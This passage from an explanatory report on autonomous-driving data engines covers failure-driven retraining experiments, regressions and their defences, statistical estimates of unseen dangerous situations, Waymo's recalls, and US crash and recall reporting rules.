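| Fixed replays of altered failures | 82.6 | 62.7 | 87.2% | 32.5 |
| Interactive simulation of failures | 88.5 | 61.9 | 78.0% | 56.7 |
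| Interactive simulation with varied traffic | 89.0 | 59.8 | 88.9% | 47.7 |

Training on recordings of failures made the model's plans for rare scenes look much better, but the model failed as often as before when it drove in closed-loop simulation. Training on fixed replays raised the success rate, but the car's progress fell by almost a third, so part of the gain seems to have come from more timid driving. Training in interactive simulation with varied traffic cut the failure rate from 26 to 11 percent with no loss of progress.

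The researchers chose test scenes in which baseline models tended to fail, so almost any change to the model might have helped a little. That can't explain the whole improvement, because extra training on common scenes made the results worse. The gain therefore extends to new scenes similar to the recorded ones. One in nine of the new scenes still ended in failure, and the method cannot find a type of failure absent from the logs.

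Li, Chen and colleagues also varied the amount of ordinary training data from 12,000 to 103,000 scenes. Performance on common scenes improved steadily, while gains on rare ones levelled off. Training the 50,000-scene model on failures produced a larger gain than doubling its data would have. Matching the closed-loop result with ordinary data would take an estimated 10 to 14 times as much, but that estimate extrapolates well beyond the range they measured. The result weakens the case for collecting more driving data indiscriminately, but it is less relevant to Tesla's triggers, which select rare events.

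### Five rounds

World Engine's main results come from a single round. When the researchers tried several rounds, their fairly small model became unstable. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports five completed rounds with two larger models, which turn camera images and a navigation instruction into a planned path.

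Luo and colleagues inserted a parked vehicle into real street scenes and made a pedestrian step out from behind it, 1.1 to 2 seconds ahead of the car. They kept only scenarios in which the car could still brake in time. After each training round, they measured how often the model failed at each warning time and generated more training scenarios where it failed most. They set aside 200 scenarios from other streets for the final test. The table gives the percentage of planned paths that avoided a collision, with each path starting just before the pedestrian appeared.

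| Model | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive | 39.0 | 66.7 | 70.8 | 75.1 | 74.6 | 76.5 |
| AutoVLA | 26.1 | 39.6 | 51.9 | 54.4 | 57.8 | 57.9 |

The first round produced about three quarters of ReCogDrive's improvement, and the last two rounds added less than four points to either model. With the same amount of training, targeting the failures reached 75.1 percent, compared with 69.1 percent for random selection. But progress slowed while many plans still ended in a collision, even though the researchers had made the training data specifically for this one family of scenarios.

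Both models mainly learned to slow down before they reached the parked vehicle, and they remained poor at braking once the pedestrian appeared. Slowing down early is sensible, as careful drivers do the same, but the models may do it only when they see a parked vehicle, so it might not help if a child ran out from behind a hedge.

AutoVLA planned better after this training but drove worse. In closed-loop simulation, it hit the pedestrian in 74.9 percent of runs, up from 35.6 percent. Luo and colleagues then let it drive in the simulator and had a rule-based expert supply the right path from wherever the model had ended up. Two rounds of this reduced the collision rate to 12.3 percent. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) also found that training on generated dangerous scenes improved the plans of two other models, but that the benefit in closed-loop driving varied between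 them.

### How a correction breaks something else

Regressions arise because training shifts weights that the network also needs for old cases, in whatever direction reduces the error on the new examples. One small step changes the error on an old case by approximately:

−η (g_old · g_new)

Here g_old and g_new list how strongly each weight affects the error on the old case and on the new examples, and η is the size of the step. The step reduces both errors if the dot product of the two lists is positive, but increases the error on the old case if it is negative. The dot product can easily be negative when the new examples teach the car to brake beside parked vans and the old case requires it to drive past one.

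The proportion of dangerous scenes in the training data matters too. A pedestrian might step out from behind one parked van in 10,000, but do so in half of the scenes a developer adds after an accident. The network may then treat every van as a likely danger. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues paired their pedestrian scenarios with otherwise identical ones in which nobody appeared. When they left out the scenarios without pedestrians, ReCogDrive's plans avoided the pedestrian 94.4 percent of the time, up from 75.1. But with nobody there, its plans covered only 22 percent of the distance the expert would have driven, compared with 67 percent. This overcautious version would have scored higher on a test suite that counted only collisions.

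A drop in total failures can also hide new errors. Suppose the old version fails 100 of 10,000 tests and the new one fails 60, including 30 that the old version passed. The update has fixed 70 cases and broken 30, but a developer who compares only the totals sees 40 fewer failures.

Some of the abilities a model loses in training are not measured by the tests. According to *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026), ReCogDrive overlooked kerbs and rocks that its underlying image-and-language model had recognised before researchers trained it on driving data. Additional training can also lower performance. In *MindDrive* (2025), the success rate of a model trained by reinforcement learning in simulation peaked at 55.1 percent after two passes. Further passes reduced the rate to 45.1 percent, which the paper attributes to the model forgetting what it had learned earlier.

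### What the defences achieve

The simplest defence is replay, which mixes old data with the new. Luo and colleagues trained ReCogDrive for four rounds with different shares of ordinary driving data. Without any, its error on ordinary driving rose by 41.3 percent. When half of the training data was ordinary driving, the error rose by only 4.3 percent, and the share of plans that avoided the pedestrian fell slightly, from 79.6 to 76.7 percent. Increasing the share of ordinary driving data to 80 percent brought no further benefit. Replay therefore prevented most of the rise in average error, although the model could still have lost a rare skill without this showing in the average.

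Replay works less well when corrections accumulate. Luo and colleagues next taught the models to stop at stop signs. Four rounds raised the original ReCogDrive's rate of correct stops from 0 to 66.7 percent. The version that had already learned about hidden pedestrians reached only 35.8 percent, perhaps because examples of the older skill took up part of the training data. It kept most of that skill, with its share of collision-free plans falling from 76.5 to 73.3 percent. The stop-sign test used only two intersections where the car had to stop, so the exact figures are uncertain.

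A regression suite can serve as a gate that rejects new versions that do worse. In the pedestrian experiment, ReCogDrive's fourth round produced a version that scored 70.1 percent on the final test, down from 75.1 percent for the previous version. The gate had rejected the new version using separate development scenarios. It could detect the decline only because those scenarios covered the skill that had deteriorated.

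Developers can also penalise regressions during training. World Engine's training maximises:

reward − λ × (difference between the new and the old driving policy)

A larger λ keeps the model closer to its old behaviour, which protects existing skills but also weakens the correction, because the penalty applies to every change. A more selective penalty would apply only where the old version was right, but the developer would need to know where that was. World Engine's performance on common scenes improved, but the comparisons varied the training data and not the penalty, so it is unknown how much the penalty contributed.

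Staged rollout helps only if somebody notices a regression before the whole fleet has the update. If a new version goes first to 5 percent of a fleet that drives two million miles a week, a fault that occurs once per million miles has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in the first week. Waymo's August 2025 release had reached most of its fleet before the first known school bus violation that the company traced to it.

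*AutoAgent0* avoids retraining. It checks each planned path against written rules and separate detectors, much like Waymo's validation layer, and looks for another manoeuvre if the path fails. It improved the Fail2Drive results of all three driving models that the researchers combined it with. It cannot make the network forget anything, but it can introduce new failures. In some cases where it prevented a collision, the car stopped and did not continue.

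### From the simulator to the road

Luo and colleagues tested three versions of ReCogDrive on a full-size van in an empty car park, using a rope to pull a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked vehicle. The original passed safely in one of five trials, the version trained on planned paths in four, and the version with additional closed-loop training in two. In simulation, the closed-loop version had passed safely 85.9 percent of the time, compared with 42.9 percent for the version trained only on planned paths. With five trials each, chance alone would produce a lead at least as large as four to two about a quarter of the time, so the reversal may be an accident, but it is still a reason not to choose between versions on simulated scores alone.

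The evidence closest to production comes from Huawei, whose driver assistance system is used in more than a million cars. *World Engine* applied its method to a Huawei model trained on 80,000 hours of driving. In the company's closed-loop simulator, collisions with cars cutting in fell by 45.5 percent, and collisions with pedestrians and cyclists in rare scenarios fell by 15.8 percent. Collisions with moving road users also fell by 13.2 percent in nearly 11,000 common scenarios, so the method did not seem to harm ordinary driving. Several members of the *World Engine* team work at Huawei. The paper reports these results only as relative changes, so readers can't tell how many collisions remained.

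In road tests in Shanghai, the retrained model drove about 200 kilometres without an intervention, while the original needed one intervention. This is very weak evidence of improvement, because a model that needs an intervention every 200 kilometres on average would complete that distance without one 37 percent of the time.

Simulators may also make dangerous situations look more survivable than they are. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) points out that driving logs contain almost only interactions that ended safely. A simulator trained on them learns from many near misses and very few crashes, so it may let a car escape situations in which a real one would crash. In reconstructed scenes like World Engine's, the images also deteriorate when the car moves far from the recorded path.

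The figures for forgetting probably carry over least to deployed fleets, because the experiments used research models and modest datasets. Li, Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether larger models can absorb repeated corrections without losing stability. Waymo's steady injury rate suggests that its system avoids forgetting as severe as ReCogDrive's when trained without replay, but it isn't evidence that the system avoids regressions in rare situations.

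## How fast unseen dangerous situations run out

Suppose retraining worked perfectly, so that a developer permanently fixed each kind of dangerous situation the first time one of its vehicles encountered it. Then only kinds that no vehicle had yet encountered could cause harm. The unseen mass is the combined rate per mile at which those situations occur, and the data engine converges only as fast as this rate falls.

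### Estimating what has not happened yet

Let situation type i occur at random, independently of the other types, at an average rate of p_i per mile. The chance that a fleet drives n miles without meeting it is e^(−p_i n). A type that the fleet has met adds nothing to the remaining danger, while one it has not met adds p_i. The expected unseen mass is therefore:

M(n) = Σ p_i e^(−p_i n)

A developer can't calculate this sum directly, because it doesn't know the rates of situations it has never seen. But the chance that the fleet has met type i exactly once is p_i n e^(−p_i n), which is n times that type's term in the sum. Adding up these chances over all types gives the expected number of types seen exactly once, so:

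M(n) = (expected number of types seen exactly once) / n

The Good–Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, predicts how often a fleet will meet types of dangerous situation that are not yet in its log. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the number of miles driven. If a log of 100 million miles contains 40 such types, the estimated rate is 0.4 per million miles, or about one new type every 2.5 million miles. If another 15 types occurred exactly twice, the standard error is √(40 + 2 × 15) divided by 100 million, or about 0.08 per million miles, so the true rate is probably between 0.24 and 0.56 per million miles.

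The developer has to keep counting a situation after fixing it. If the car meets a second mattress, that counts as a second sighting even if the car now avoids it easily. The estimate also depends on how engineers divide situations into types. Engineers who log white and brown mattresses separately will get more types seen once, and so a higher estimate, than engineers who log everything as "debris". The formula is right only if each type covers exactly the situations that one patch fixes. A patch may fix fewer situations than engineers assume. In Fail2Drive, for example, a planner mastered a construction site but failed when the cones disappeared.

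### Equal types and long tails

If N types are equally common and together occur at a rate of Λ per mile, the sum becomes:

M(n) = Λ e^(−Λn/N)

If there are 100 types of dangerous situation and each occurs once per 100 million miles, the unseen mass falls tenfold every 230 million miles.

A power law is a common way to describe a long tail. The type ranked i by frequency then occurs at a rate proportional to i^(−a). The exponent a has to be greater than 1, because otherwise the rates would add up to infinity, and the closer it is to 1, the more of the danger lies in rare types. After n miles, the fleet has probably met the types with rates well above 1/n and few of those with rates well below it. The dividing line falls at a rank proportional to n^(1/a). Adding up the rates beyond that rank gives:

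M(n) ∝ n^(−(1 − 1/a))

The table shows the total miles a fleet would have to drive to reduce the unseen mass from its level at one million miles, assuming the power law already holds at that point.

| Reduction | 100 equally common types | Power law, a = 2 | Power law, a = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 230 million miles | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| 100-fold | 460 million | 10 billion | 10^18 |
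| 1,000-fold | 690 million | 1 trillion | 10^24 |

With a = 2, every tenfold reduction takes 100 times as many miles, and with a = 1.2, it takes a million times as many. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, according to Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*. At a = 1.2, a fleet would need to drive as far as all Americans do in four months to get its first tenfold reduction, and as far as they would in more than 300,000 years to get the next. No developer appears to have published the counts outsiders would need to estimate a.

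### The march of nines

Karpathy, who had by then left Tesla, described progress in self-driving as a "march of nines" in an October 2025 interview. Going from 90 to 99 percent reliability adds a nine, as does going from 99 to 99.9 percent, and he said every nine takes the same amount of work. In his roughly five years at Tesla, the team added two or three nines.

If work means miles, his description of constant work per tenfold reduction fits equally common types and contradicts both power laws, but if it means fixes, it fits neither case. With 100 equally common types, the first tenfold reduction takes about 90 fixes, the second takes 9 and the third takes 1. With a power law, the number of types a fleet has met grows as n^(1/a), so each tenfold reduction takes 10 times as many fixes as the one before at a = 2, and 100,000 times as many at a = 1.2. The number of fixes per reduction can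 then stay constant only if each fix covers more types than the last.

Karpathy may have meant that each nine takes the same amount of time, which would be true even with a long tail if a fleet's total mileage doubled every year. The total would then grow a hundredfold in under seven years and a millionfold in about 20. A small fleet can keep doubling its mileage for a while, but not once it does a large share of all driving. Waymo passed its first million miles without a driver in January 2023, according to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (2023), and reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. With perfect fixes, that growth would have cut the unseen mass about 16-fold at a = 2 but only 2.5-fold at a = 1.2. Both figures are probably too high, because Waymo had already learned from years of supervised driving.

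The required reliability is also uncertain. Russell Ong of the data-labelling company iMerit told Tech Brew (2026) that many executives would be comfortable if the requirement were 99.9 percent, but that car makers have learned it is closer to 99.997 percent. Going from 99.9 to 99.997 percent would reduce failures 33-fold and take about 1,100 times the miles at a = 2.

A growing fleet can encounter more new types of danger each year even as each mile becomes safer. At a = 2, if mileage doubles every year, each mile is about 29 percent less likely to involve a new type than the year before, but the fleet encounters 41 percent more new types. News reports of strange robotaxi failures could therefore become more frequent even if the data engine is working.

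### Koopman's heavy tail

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, argued that fixing problems as they appear may never make a vehicle safe. He compared two cases in which a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once per million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurs once per 100 million miles, so a billion miles of testing reveal each kind about ten times and, with luck, the developer fixes them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurs once per 100 billion miles, and the same testing reveals only about 1 percent of them. Fixing those roughly 1,000 kinds raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

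Koopman's argument holds even without an infinite tail or a power law. Both of his examples have a finite number of equally common types of dangerous situation, so the unseen mass eventually falls exponentially. But with 100,000 types, the first tenfold reduction takes 230 billion miles.

A developer could tell the two cases apart long before driving a billion miles. After 100 million miles, its fleet would have had about 100 surprises in either case. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, about 26 would have turned up more than once, whereas with 100,000 kinds there would probably be no repeats. If engineers keep seeing problems they recognise, the data engine has a good chance of converging.

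*What's Hard About Long Tails?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason to expect many types of dangerous situation. Situations vary in many ways at once, so the number of rare combinations grows exponentially, and patching one doesn't fix the others. Ten features that can each be present or absent, such as rain, low sun and cones, give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. But most of these should be harmless, because a car that copes with rain and low sun separately will often cope with them together. *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) counts a combination as an edge case only if it is rare and also needs special attention in the design.

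The essay also considers the objection that real tails end somewhere. An insurance company, for example, can't owe more than the value of everything it covers. In driving, a similar limit applies to the damage from one crash but not to the number of ways to crash. A comment on *What's Hard About Long Tails?* suggests a threshold instead of a power law: self-driving cars become useful only at very high reliability, so progress can seem slow even if the tail is quite ordinary.

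Waymo's cars have had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, far below the human rate. That total includes crashes from both known and new types of situation, so new types that injure people cannot have occurred much more often than that, on average, in the places where Waymo has driven. This limit is much less informative about deaths, which are too rare, and about roads or weather that the cars have avoided.

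Koopman accepts that developers don't have to find every edge case. In his more recent *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he asks whether they can catch enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk. He thinks this is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. He counts anything missing from or under-represented in the training data as an edge case, however common it is on the road. He doubts that retraining always fixes such cases, and cites the example of the school buses that Austin's school district lent Waymo for testing.

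### Handling a situation nobody has met

A vehicle can survive a new situation without training on it if it notices that something is wrong and slows down or asks for help. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman's summary of an early version of his argument, calls for vehicles that can detect a surprise and stay safe while uncertain. If h is the share of new situations in which this works, the harmful part of the unseen mass is:

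(1 − h) × M(n)

Getting safe help in 90 percent of new situations would immediately cut the danger to a tenth. At a = 2, achieving the same reduction by discovering the situations would take 100 times as many miles.

Remote assistance is the industry's main way of raising h, and Koopman regards it as part of the driving system. For it to work, the car has to request help when it needs it, the remote worker has to understand the scene, and there has to be enough time and control to resolve it. Someone also has to limit the worker's mistakes, which the car usually can't correct. Requesting help at the right time is difficult because learned software tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The Waymo car on East Oltorf Street did send a question about the school bus, but the remote worker gave the wrong answer. A power cut or earthquake could also make hundreds of cars request help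 at once, and there may be too few workers to respond.

### A good average and a repeatable failure

In *Driving The Long Tail*, Mobileye executives Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) object to judging safety by the average distance between failures. They imagine a motorcyclist lying in the road after a fall, facing oncoming traffic. If this happens extremely rarely, a car that runs over the rider every time can still have an excellent average. Ordinary training also does little to correct the failure, because a scene with probability p contributes only about p to the average error that training reduces.

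They propose to minimise the error in the worst scenario instead:

minimise, over the network's parameters, the largest average error in any scenario s

Each scenario's average covers many variations of it, so one bad label or freak image doesn't dominate the training. Mobileye uses Meteor to find the worst scenario.

This objective doesn't account for how often a scenario occurs. A developer following it strictly might spend months on a scenario that happens once in 10 billion miles while a more common fault injured people every week. But a rare, repeatable failure can become frequent without warning when a service enters a new city, and most people would not accept a driver who reliably ran over fallen motorcyclists, even if motorcyclists rarely fell. Developers probably need both this objective and a measure that accounts for frequency.

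Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also answer the heavy-tail argument. They agree that the tail is huge but call it "enumerable" with the right tools, because one named scenario can stand for countless individual scenes. If Meteor can group Koopman's 100,000 surprises into 100 scenarios that each have one fix, fixing them becomes easy instead of hopeless. But they also define a repeatable error as a scenario the tool can name, so the list leaves out any failure that the tool can't describe or that is absent from Mobileye's recordings.

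*Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), a companion article, argues that learning from the tail is slower than discovering what is in it. It analyses a deliberately simple network trained on scenes in their natural proportions. After T examples, the useful signal from a rare type of scene with probability p has grown in proportion to pT. Ordinary scenes with several correct answers push the network back and forth at random, adding noise that grows as √(T/d), where d is the number of input dimensions. The signal stands out only when the ratio of the two, p√(Td), is large enough, so the network needs roughly 1/(dp²) examples to learn the type but only about 1/p to see it once.

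For a power law, this halves the exponent from 1 − 1/a to (1 − 1/a)/2. At a = 2, a tenfold reduction then takes 10,000 times the data instead of 100 times. This limit applies to one way of training and not to data engines in general, because collecting more examples of a failure raises p in the training set. Triggers and Meteor are designed to do this. The company has a commercial interest in the comparison, but the derivation supports the experiments in which training on selected failures achieved more than adding ordinary driving.

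### When a floor remains

The formulas above hold if every fix works. If a fix works with probability q and the developer tries again after each new encounter, successful fixes of type i arrive at a rate of q p_i per mile. The remaining danger is then M(qn). When half of the fixes fail, the fleet needs twice the miles to reach the same level of danger, but the danger still falls towards zero. It stays above zero only if some types can't be fixed, for example because the sensors can't detect them. The danger then falls towards the combined rate of those types.

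Failed fixes explain Waymo's school bus violations better than a long tail of rare situations does. Tech Brew points out that stopped school buses are too common to be an edge case in the usual sense. A fleet encounters common situations early, so it can keep failing in them only if its fixes are incomplete or new software undoes them.

Such regressions do create a floor. Suppose that updates undo each fix at an average rate of r per mile. In the long run, type i is unfixed for a share r/(r + p_i) of the miles, and the failure rate settles at:

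Σ p_i r / (r + p_i)

With 100 types that each occur once per 100 million miles, and an r of one per 500 million miles, the failure rate falls from 1 per million miles to a floor of 0.17. A type that occurs at a rate much higher than r adds about r to the floor, however common it is, because each regression causes about one failure before the developer fixes it again. Better regression tests lower r. A larger fleet also lowers r if the developer releases updates at the same pace, because it drives more miles between releases, but the number of regressions per year doesn't fall.

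Changes in the world also keep unseen dangerous situations from running out. If ten new types of dangerous situation appear on the roads each year and stay, a fleet of any size will in the long run meet about ten types a year for the first time. A larger fleet meets each type sooner and drives more miles per first encounter, but it can't reduce the yearly number to zero.

Widening the ODD makes the unseen mass jump. Suppose it is 0.1 per million miles on city streets and 2 per million on freeways, where the cars have never driven. If the service moves a tenth of its miles to freeways, the combined figure is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 2, or 0.29, almost three times as high as before. It falls again as the fleet learns, unless the company keeps expanding into new places.

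Types of dangerous situations may not occur independently either. Koopman, Kane and Black mention storms, clock changes and Halloween costumes, which can expose many vehicles to the same unfamiliar situation on one day. They compare this to a cyberattack on a flaw that nobody has had time to patch. Even when events are independent, a developer needs time to respond. At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would drive more than 12 million miles in the 44 days between its first known school bus case and the start of the fix's rollout. A type that occurs once per million miles would recur about a dozen times in that period, and a flood could cause as many cases in one night.

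### Meeting a danger without harm

The unseen mass counts a shadow-mode mismatch and a fatal crash alike as a first meeting. For safety, it matters a great deal which comes first. Suppose that supervised driving, shadow mode and simulation reveal a type u times as often as driverless service meets it. The chance that the developer learns of it outside driverless service is:

u / (u + 1)

If a company drives 50 supervised miles for every driverless one, and its engineers recognise one in ten encounters, u is 50 × 0.1 = 5 and they meet five sixths of such types of situation safely. When the situation is a police officer trying to direct an empty car, u is close to zero, so extra supervised miles hardly help.

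Koopman, Kane and Black argue that simulation can replace road tests of known rare events but doesn't reveal which rare events matter, so simulation raises u only for the known ones. They also warn of the "pesticide paradox", in which software that passes a test suite after repeated fixes is free only of the faults the suite can find.

Even in driverless service, a first meeting often does no harm, as when Waymo's cars entered closed lanes with nobody in the way. Let v be the chance that an encounter injures someone, and s the chance that the developer recognises an encounter that does not. If it always notices injuries, the share of types it learns about through an injury is:

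v / (v + (1 − v)s)

When v and s are both 5 percent, about half of the types hurt someone before the developer learns of them. Raising s to 50 percent reduces that share to about a tenth, even though the cars meet the same situations. A developer that investigates only collisions has a low s. Waymo's Critic could raise s and so reveal more requirements before anyone is hurt.

### 275 million miles and one software update

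Discovering dangerous types is one use of mileage. Another is to show that a system is safe enough, and Kalra and Paddock calculated in a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND how far a fleet would have to drive for that. If R is the chance of completing a mile without a failure and C is the desired confidence, the number of miles without any failure is:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same cars.

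Each death raises the required distance. Using a slightly higher human death rate than Kalra and Paddock, Koopman, Kane and Black calculated 255 million miles with no deaths, 403 million with one and 535 million with two. Waymo's 271 million miles are close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but the calculation assumes that the system didn't change, and Waymo kept changing its software.

Koopman, Kane and Black consider it generally wrong to take credit for miles driven before the last change that could affect safety, because a fix may introduce a new fault. They cite a 1993 paper on proving extremely high reliability, in which the software reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini criticised the assumption that fixes add no faults. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires a reliability claim to be supported by tests of the same software version. But it also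 describes reliability growth models, which use the trend in failures across earlier versions to predict how the next will perform. These models are useful if the trend continues, which a serious regression would prevent.

A data engine that releases software every few weeks could never accumulate 275 million miles under the strict rule. Yet ignoring all earlier miles seems too harsh when an update changes only how the car responds to one kind of sign. Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise. An assessor states a few easily defended beliefs about the system, considers every probability distribution consistent with them, and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

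Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, applied the method to a car that has driven safely in winter and now drives in summer. Their assessor starts with 80 percent confidence that the car fails in at most one of 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and 90 percent confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The assessor wants to show that the car's failure rate in summer is at most one in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in this is at least 84.4 percent. Adding 1,000 safe winter scenarios raises it to 89.9 percent.

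The 1,000 winter scenarios are therefore worth about 120 in summer, and further winter driving adds less and less. The limit on what it can add depends on the assessor's prior beliefs, including their confidence that the change did no harm. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues changed only the season and left software updates to future work on this framework. Salako and Muhammad (2026) report in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that other work has applied similar methods to changes in the vehicle, but that work also assumes the new version is an improvement. After an update, the developer would have to justify this assumption with regression tests and analysis, and evidence from old miles can support a safety claim only as far as those tests are convincing.

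Repeated tests may also be too similar. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), Salako and Zhao found cases where a flawless record gives less confidence than a record with some failures. A plausible reason is that a flawless record can mean the tests were all very similar. They also found that each additional failure greatly increases the testing needed afterwards.

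### Waymo's recalls as a discovery curve

Each new type of dangerous situation a fleet meets is a point on a discovery curve, and the slope of that curve is the unseen mass. Waymo's recalls give a very rough version of the curve. Waymo has published its mileage for some dates, and the other mileage figures in the table are interpolations. The last figure is based on the assumption that the fleet continued to drive about 16 million miles a month after June 2026.

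| Recall | Driverless miles, roughly | What the cars did | New or recurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 12 million | Hit a pickup truck on tow | New |
| June 2024 | 20 million | Hit a utility pole | New |
| May 2025 | 85 million | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | New, unless all fixed obstacles are one type |
| December 2025 | 160 million | Passed stopped school buses | New; violations continued after the patch |
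| April 2026 | 235 million | Drove into floodwater | New |
| June 2026 | 265 million | Entered closed freeway lanes at construction sites | New, after Waymo expanded to freeways |
| November 2026 | 350 million | Entered closed freeway lanes | Recurring |
| November 2026 | 350 million | Moved off after losing sight of a police officer | New |

Three of the seven new types date from the first 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and four from the roughly 220 million since. If the discovery rate had not fallen, we would expect about 2.5 in the first period and 4.5 in the second. A power law with a = 2 would give 4.2 and 2.8. Seven recalls are far too few to distinguish between the two models.

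Small counting choices also change the result. Waymo's first known school bus case dates from September 2025, so counting by first event instead of recall moves it into the earlier group. That puts four types in the earlier group and three in the later one, close to the curve for a = 2. The hand-signal recall has the same dating problem, because Waymo filed it six months after the crash. Counting by recall but treating the pole and the barriers as one type gives two and four, which looks as if discoveries are speeding up.

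Recalls are a poor sample for other reasons too. Whether a company files one depends on publicity and the regulator's attention as well as on the cars. Developers fix many faults without a recall, and anything they find in simulation or supervised driving never enters the count. One recall can also cover several causes, and the school bus recall probably should have done so. Waymo also expanded to new cities and freeways in the same period, which adds new types of dangerous situations even if the old ones are running out.

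Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor whose log records each failure but not whether the monitor braked needlessly or missed a real danger. They show that an assessor who tries to use such a log conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. A list of recalls has far less detail than that log. Waymo could draw a much better curve from its own records by counting how often its cars met each type of situation the Critic flagged, and how many types they met only once.

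## What laws and standards require after release

US federal rules do not require Waymo to publish such counts. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator mostly acts after something goes wrong. In Europe and China, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and developers also need permission for some later software updates.

### Certifying the brakes but not the braking

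NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it doesn't approve new vehicle technology in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet its safety standards. Those standards primarily assume a human driver (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for a hand or foot brake control in vehicles that no human will ever drive, while keeping the same stopping distances. *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington, quotes the agency's view that whether the brakes act appropriately in a particular situation is "an independent question". A robotaxi must therefore be able to stop within a set distance, but no federal standard requires it to stop for a school bus. State traffic law does, though police can enforce it only after a car has driven past the bus.

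### What a recall makes public

Under federal law, a manufacturer must recall a vehicle if a defect creates an unreasonable safety risk, even if the vehicle meets every standard. It must file a report under Part 573 of the federal regulations within five working days of deciding that the defect exists, regardless of when the first failure occurred. Waymo reported its flood recall on 1 May 2026, 11 days after the accident, but filed its school bus recall 79 days after the first case it knew of.

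A company may have updated every car before it files a recall. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) describes two minor crashes in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. Waymo had updated its whole fleet by 12 January and filed the recall in February. Because Waymo owns its cars, it doesn't have to notify customers, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Recalling a robotaxi fleet's software therefore serves mainly to inform the public and the regulator.

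A filing can reveal a lot about the cause. Outsiders know only from the school bus filing that Waymo's cars drove on because their software determined that the cars were in the way. Filings also list the affected software releases, the main dates and often the number of known incidents.

The filings reveal far less about testing. NHTSA's published copy of the school bus filing mentions only "successful validation" of the patch, without the number of simulated buses, the failure rate before and after, or any effect on other driving. NHTSA seems to accept brief descriptions of a remedy. It told Waymo to amend the flood filing because the final remedy was missing. Its letter on the freeway recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), contains no such instruction. That remedy was also unfinished, but Waymo had at least outlined what the new software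 would do.

After a recall, the manufacturer has to send NHTSA eight quarterly reports and three annual ones. These can show that nearly every car has the patch without showing that the patch works, as Tesla's reports on Autopilot illustrate. A recall also binds only the company that files it. Other developers can read the filing, but they don't have to test their own cars for the same fault.

NHTSA can check a patch by opening a recall query. It can then demand mileage, software histories and test data, and if the patch proves inadequate, it can press for another recall. But NHTSA decides whether to open a query, and it may wait until failures have recurred. It opened the Waymo school bus query almost a year after the company had finished installing the patch. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their answers confidential, so the public may learn much less from a query than the agency does.

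### Crash reports without mileage

NHTSA learns of many crashes through its Standing General Order, which requires named companies to report crashes that happen while automation is on or within 30 seconds of its use. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, sets these deadlines:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
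|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle towed away | Five days | No report for this alone |
| Other property damage probably above $1,000 | Following month | No report |
| Less damage, but the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Following month | No report |

Late, incomplete or false reports can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

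The order alerts NHTSA to crashes reasonably well. In May 2026, the agency began investigating Avride, another robotaxi developer, after reviewing its crash reports and video of several incidents in Texas. According to Covington, NHTSA questioned how well Avride's cars changed lanes and responded to other vehicles and to objects partly blocking the lane. Developers can test these ordinary skills before release.

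The order doesn't cover a failure that causes no crash. Waymo did not have to report its cars' school bus violations or their entries into closed freeway lanes, because by its account the cars hit nothing. In 2026, several organisations and individuals asked NHTSA to widen the order. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA refused to require companies to report near misses or total mileage, or to have their reports independently verified. It argued that near-miss reports would add to companies' work and that verification would delay reports it wants while evidence is fresh. It also described the order as an early warning system, not a means of comparing companies.

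Crash reports to NHTSA make sense as an alarm, but outsiders can't use them to judge a patch. They contain no mileage and don't track corrections, which NHTSA leaves to the recall system. Recall reports track corrections but need not include how often cars met the dangerous situation. Companies can also ask to keep three parts of a crash report confidential: the name of the automation version, whether the car was within its operational design domain (ODD), and the written account of the crash. Outsiders would often need those details to find out whether a failed patch caused a crash.

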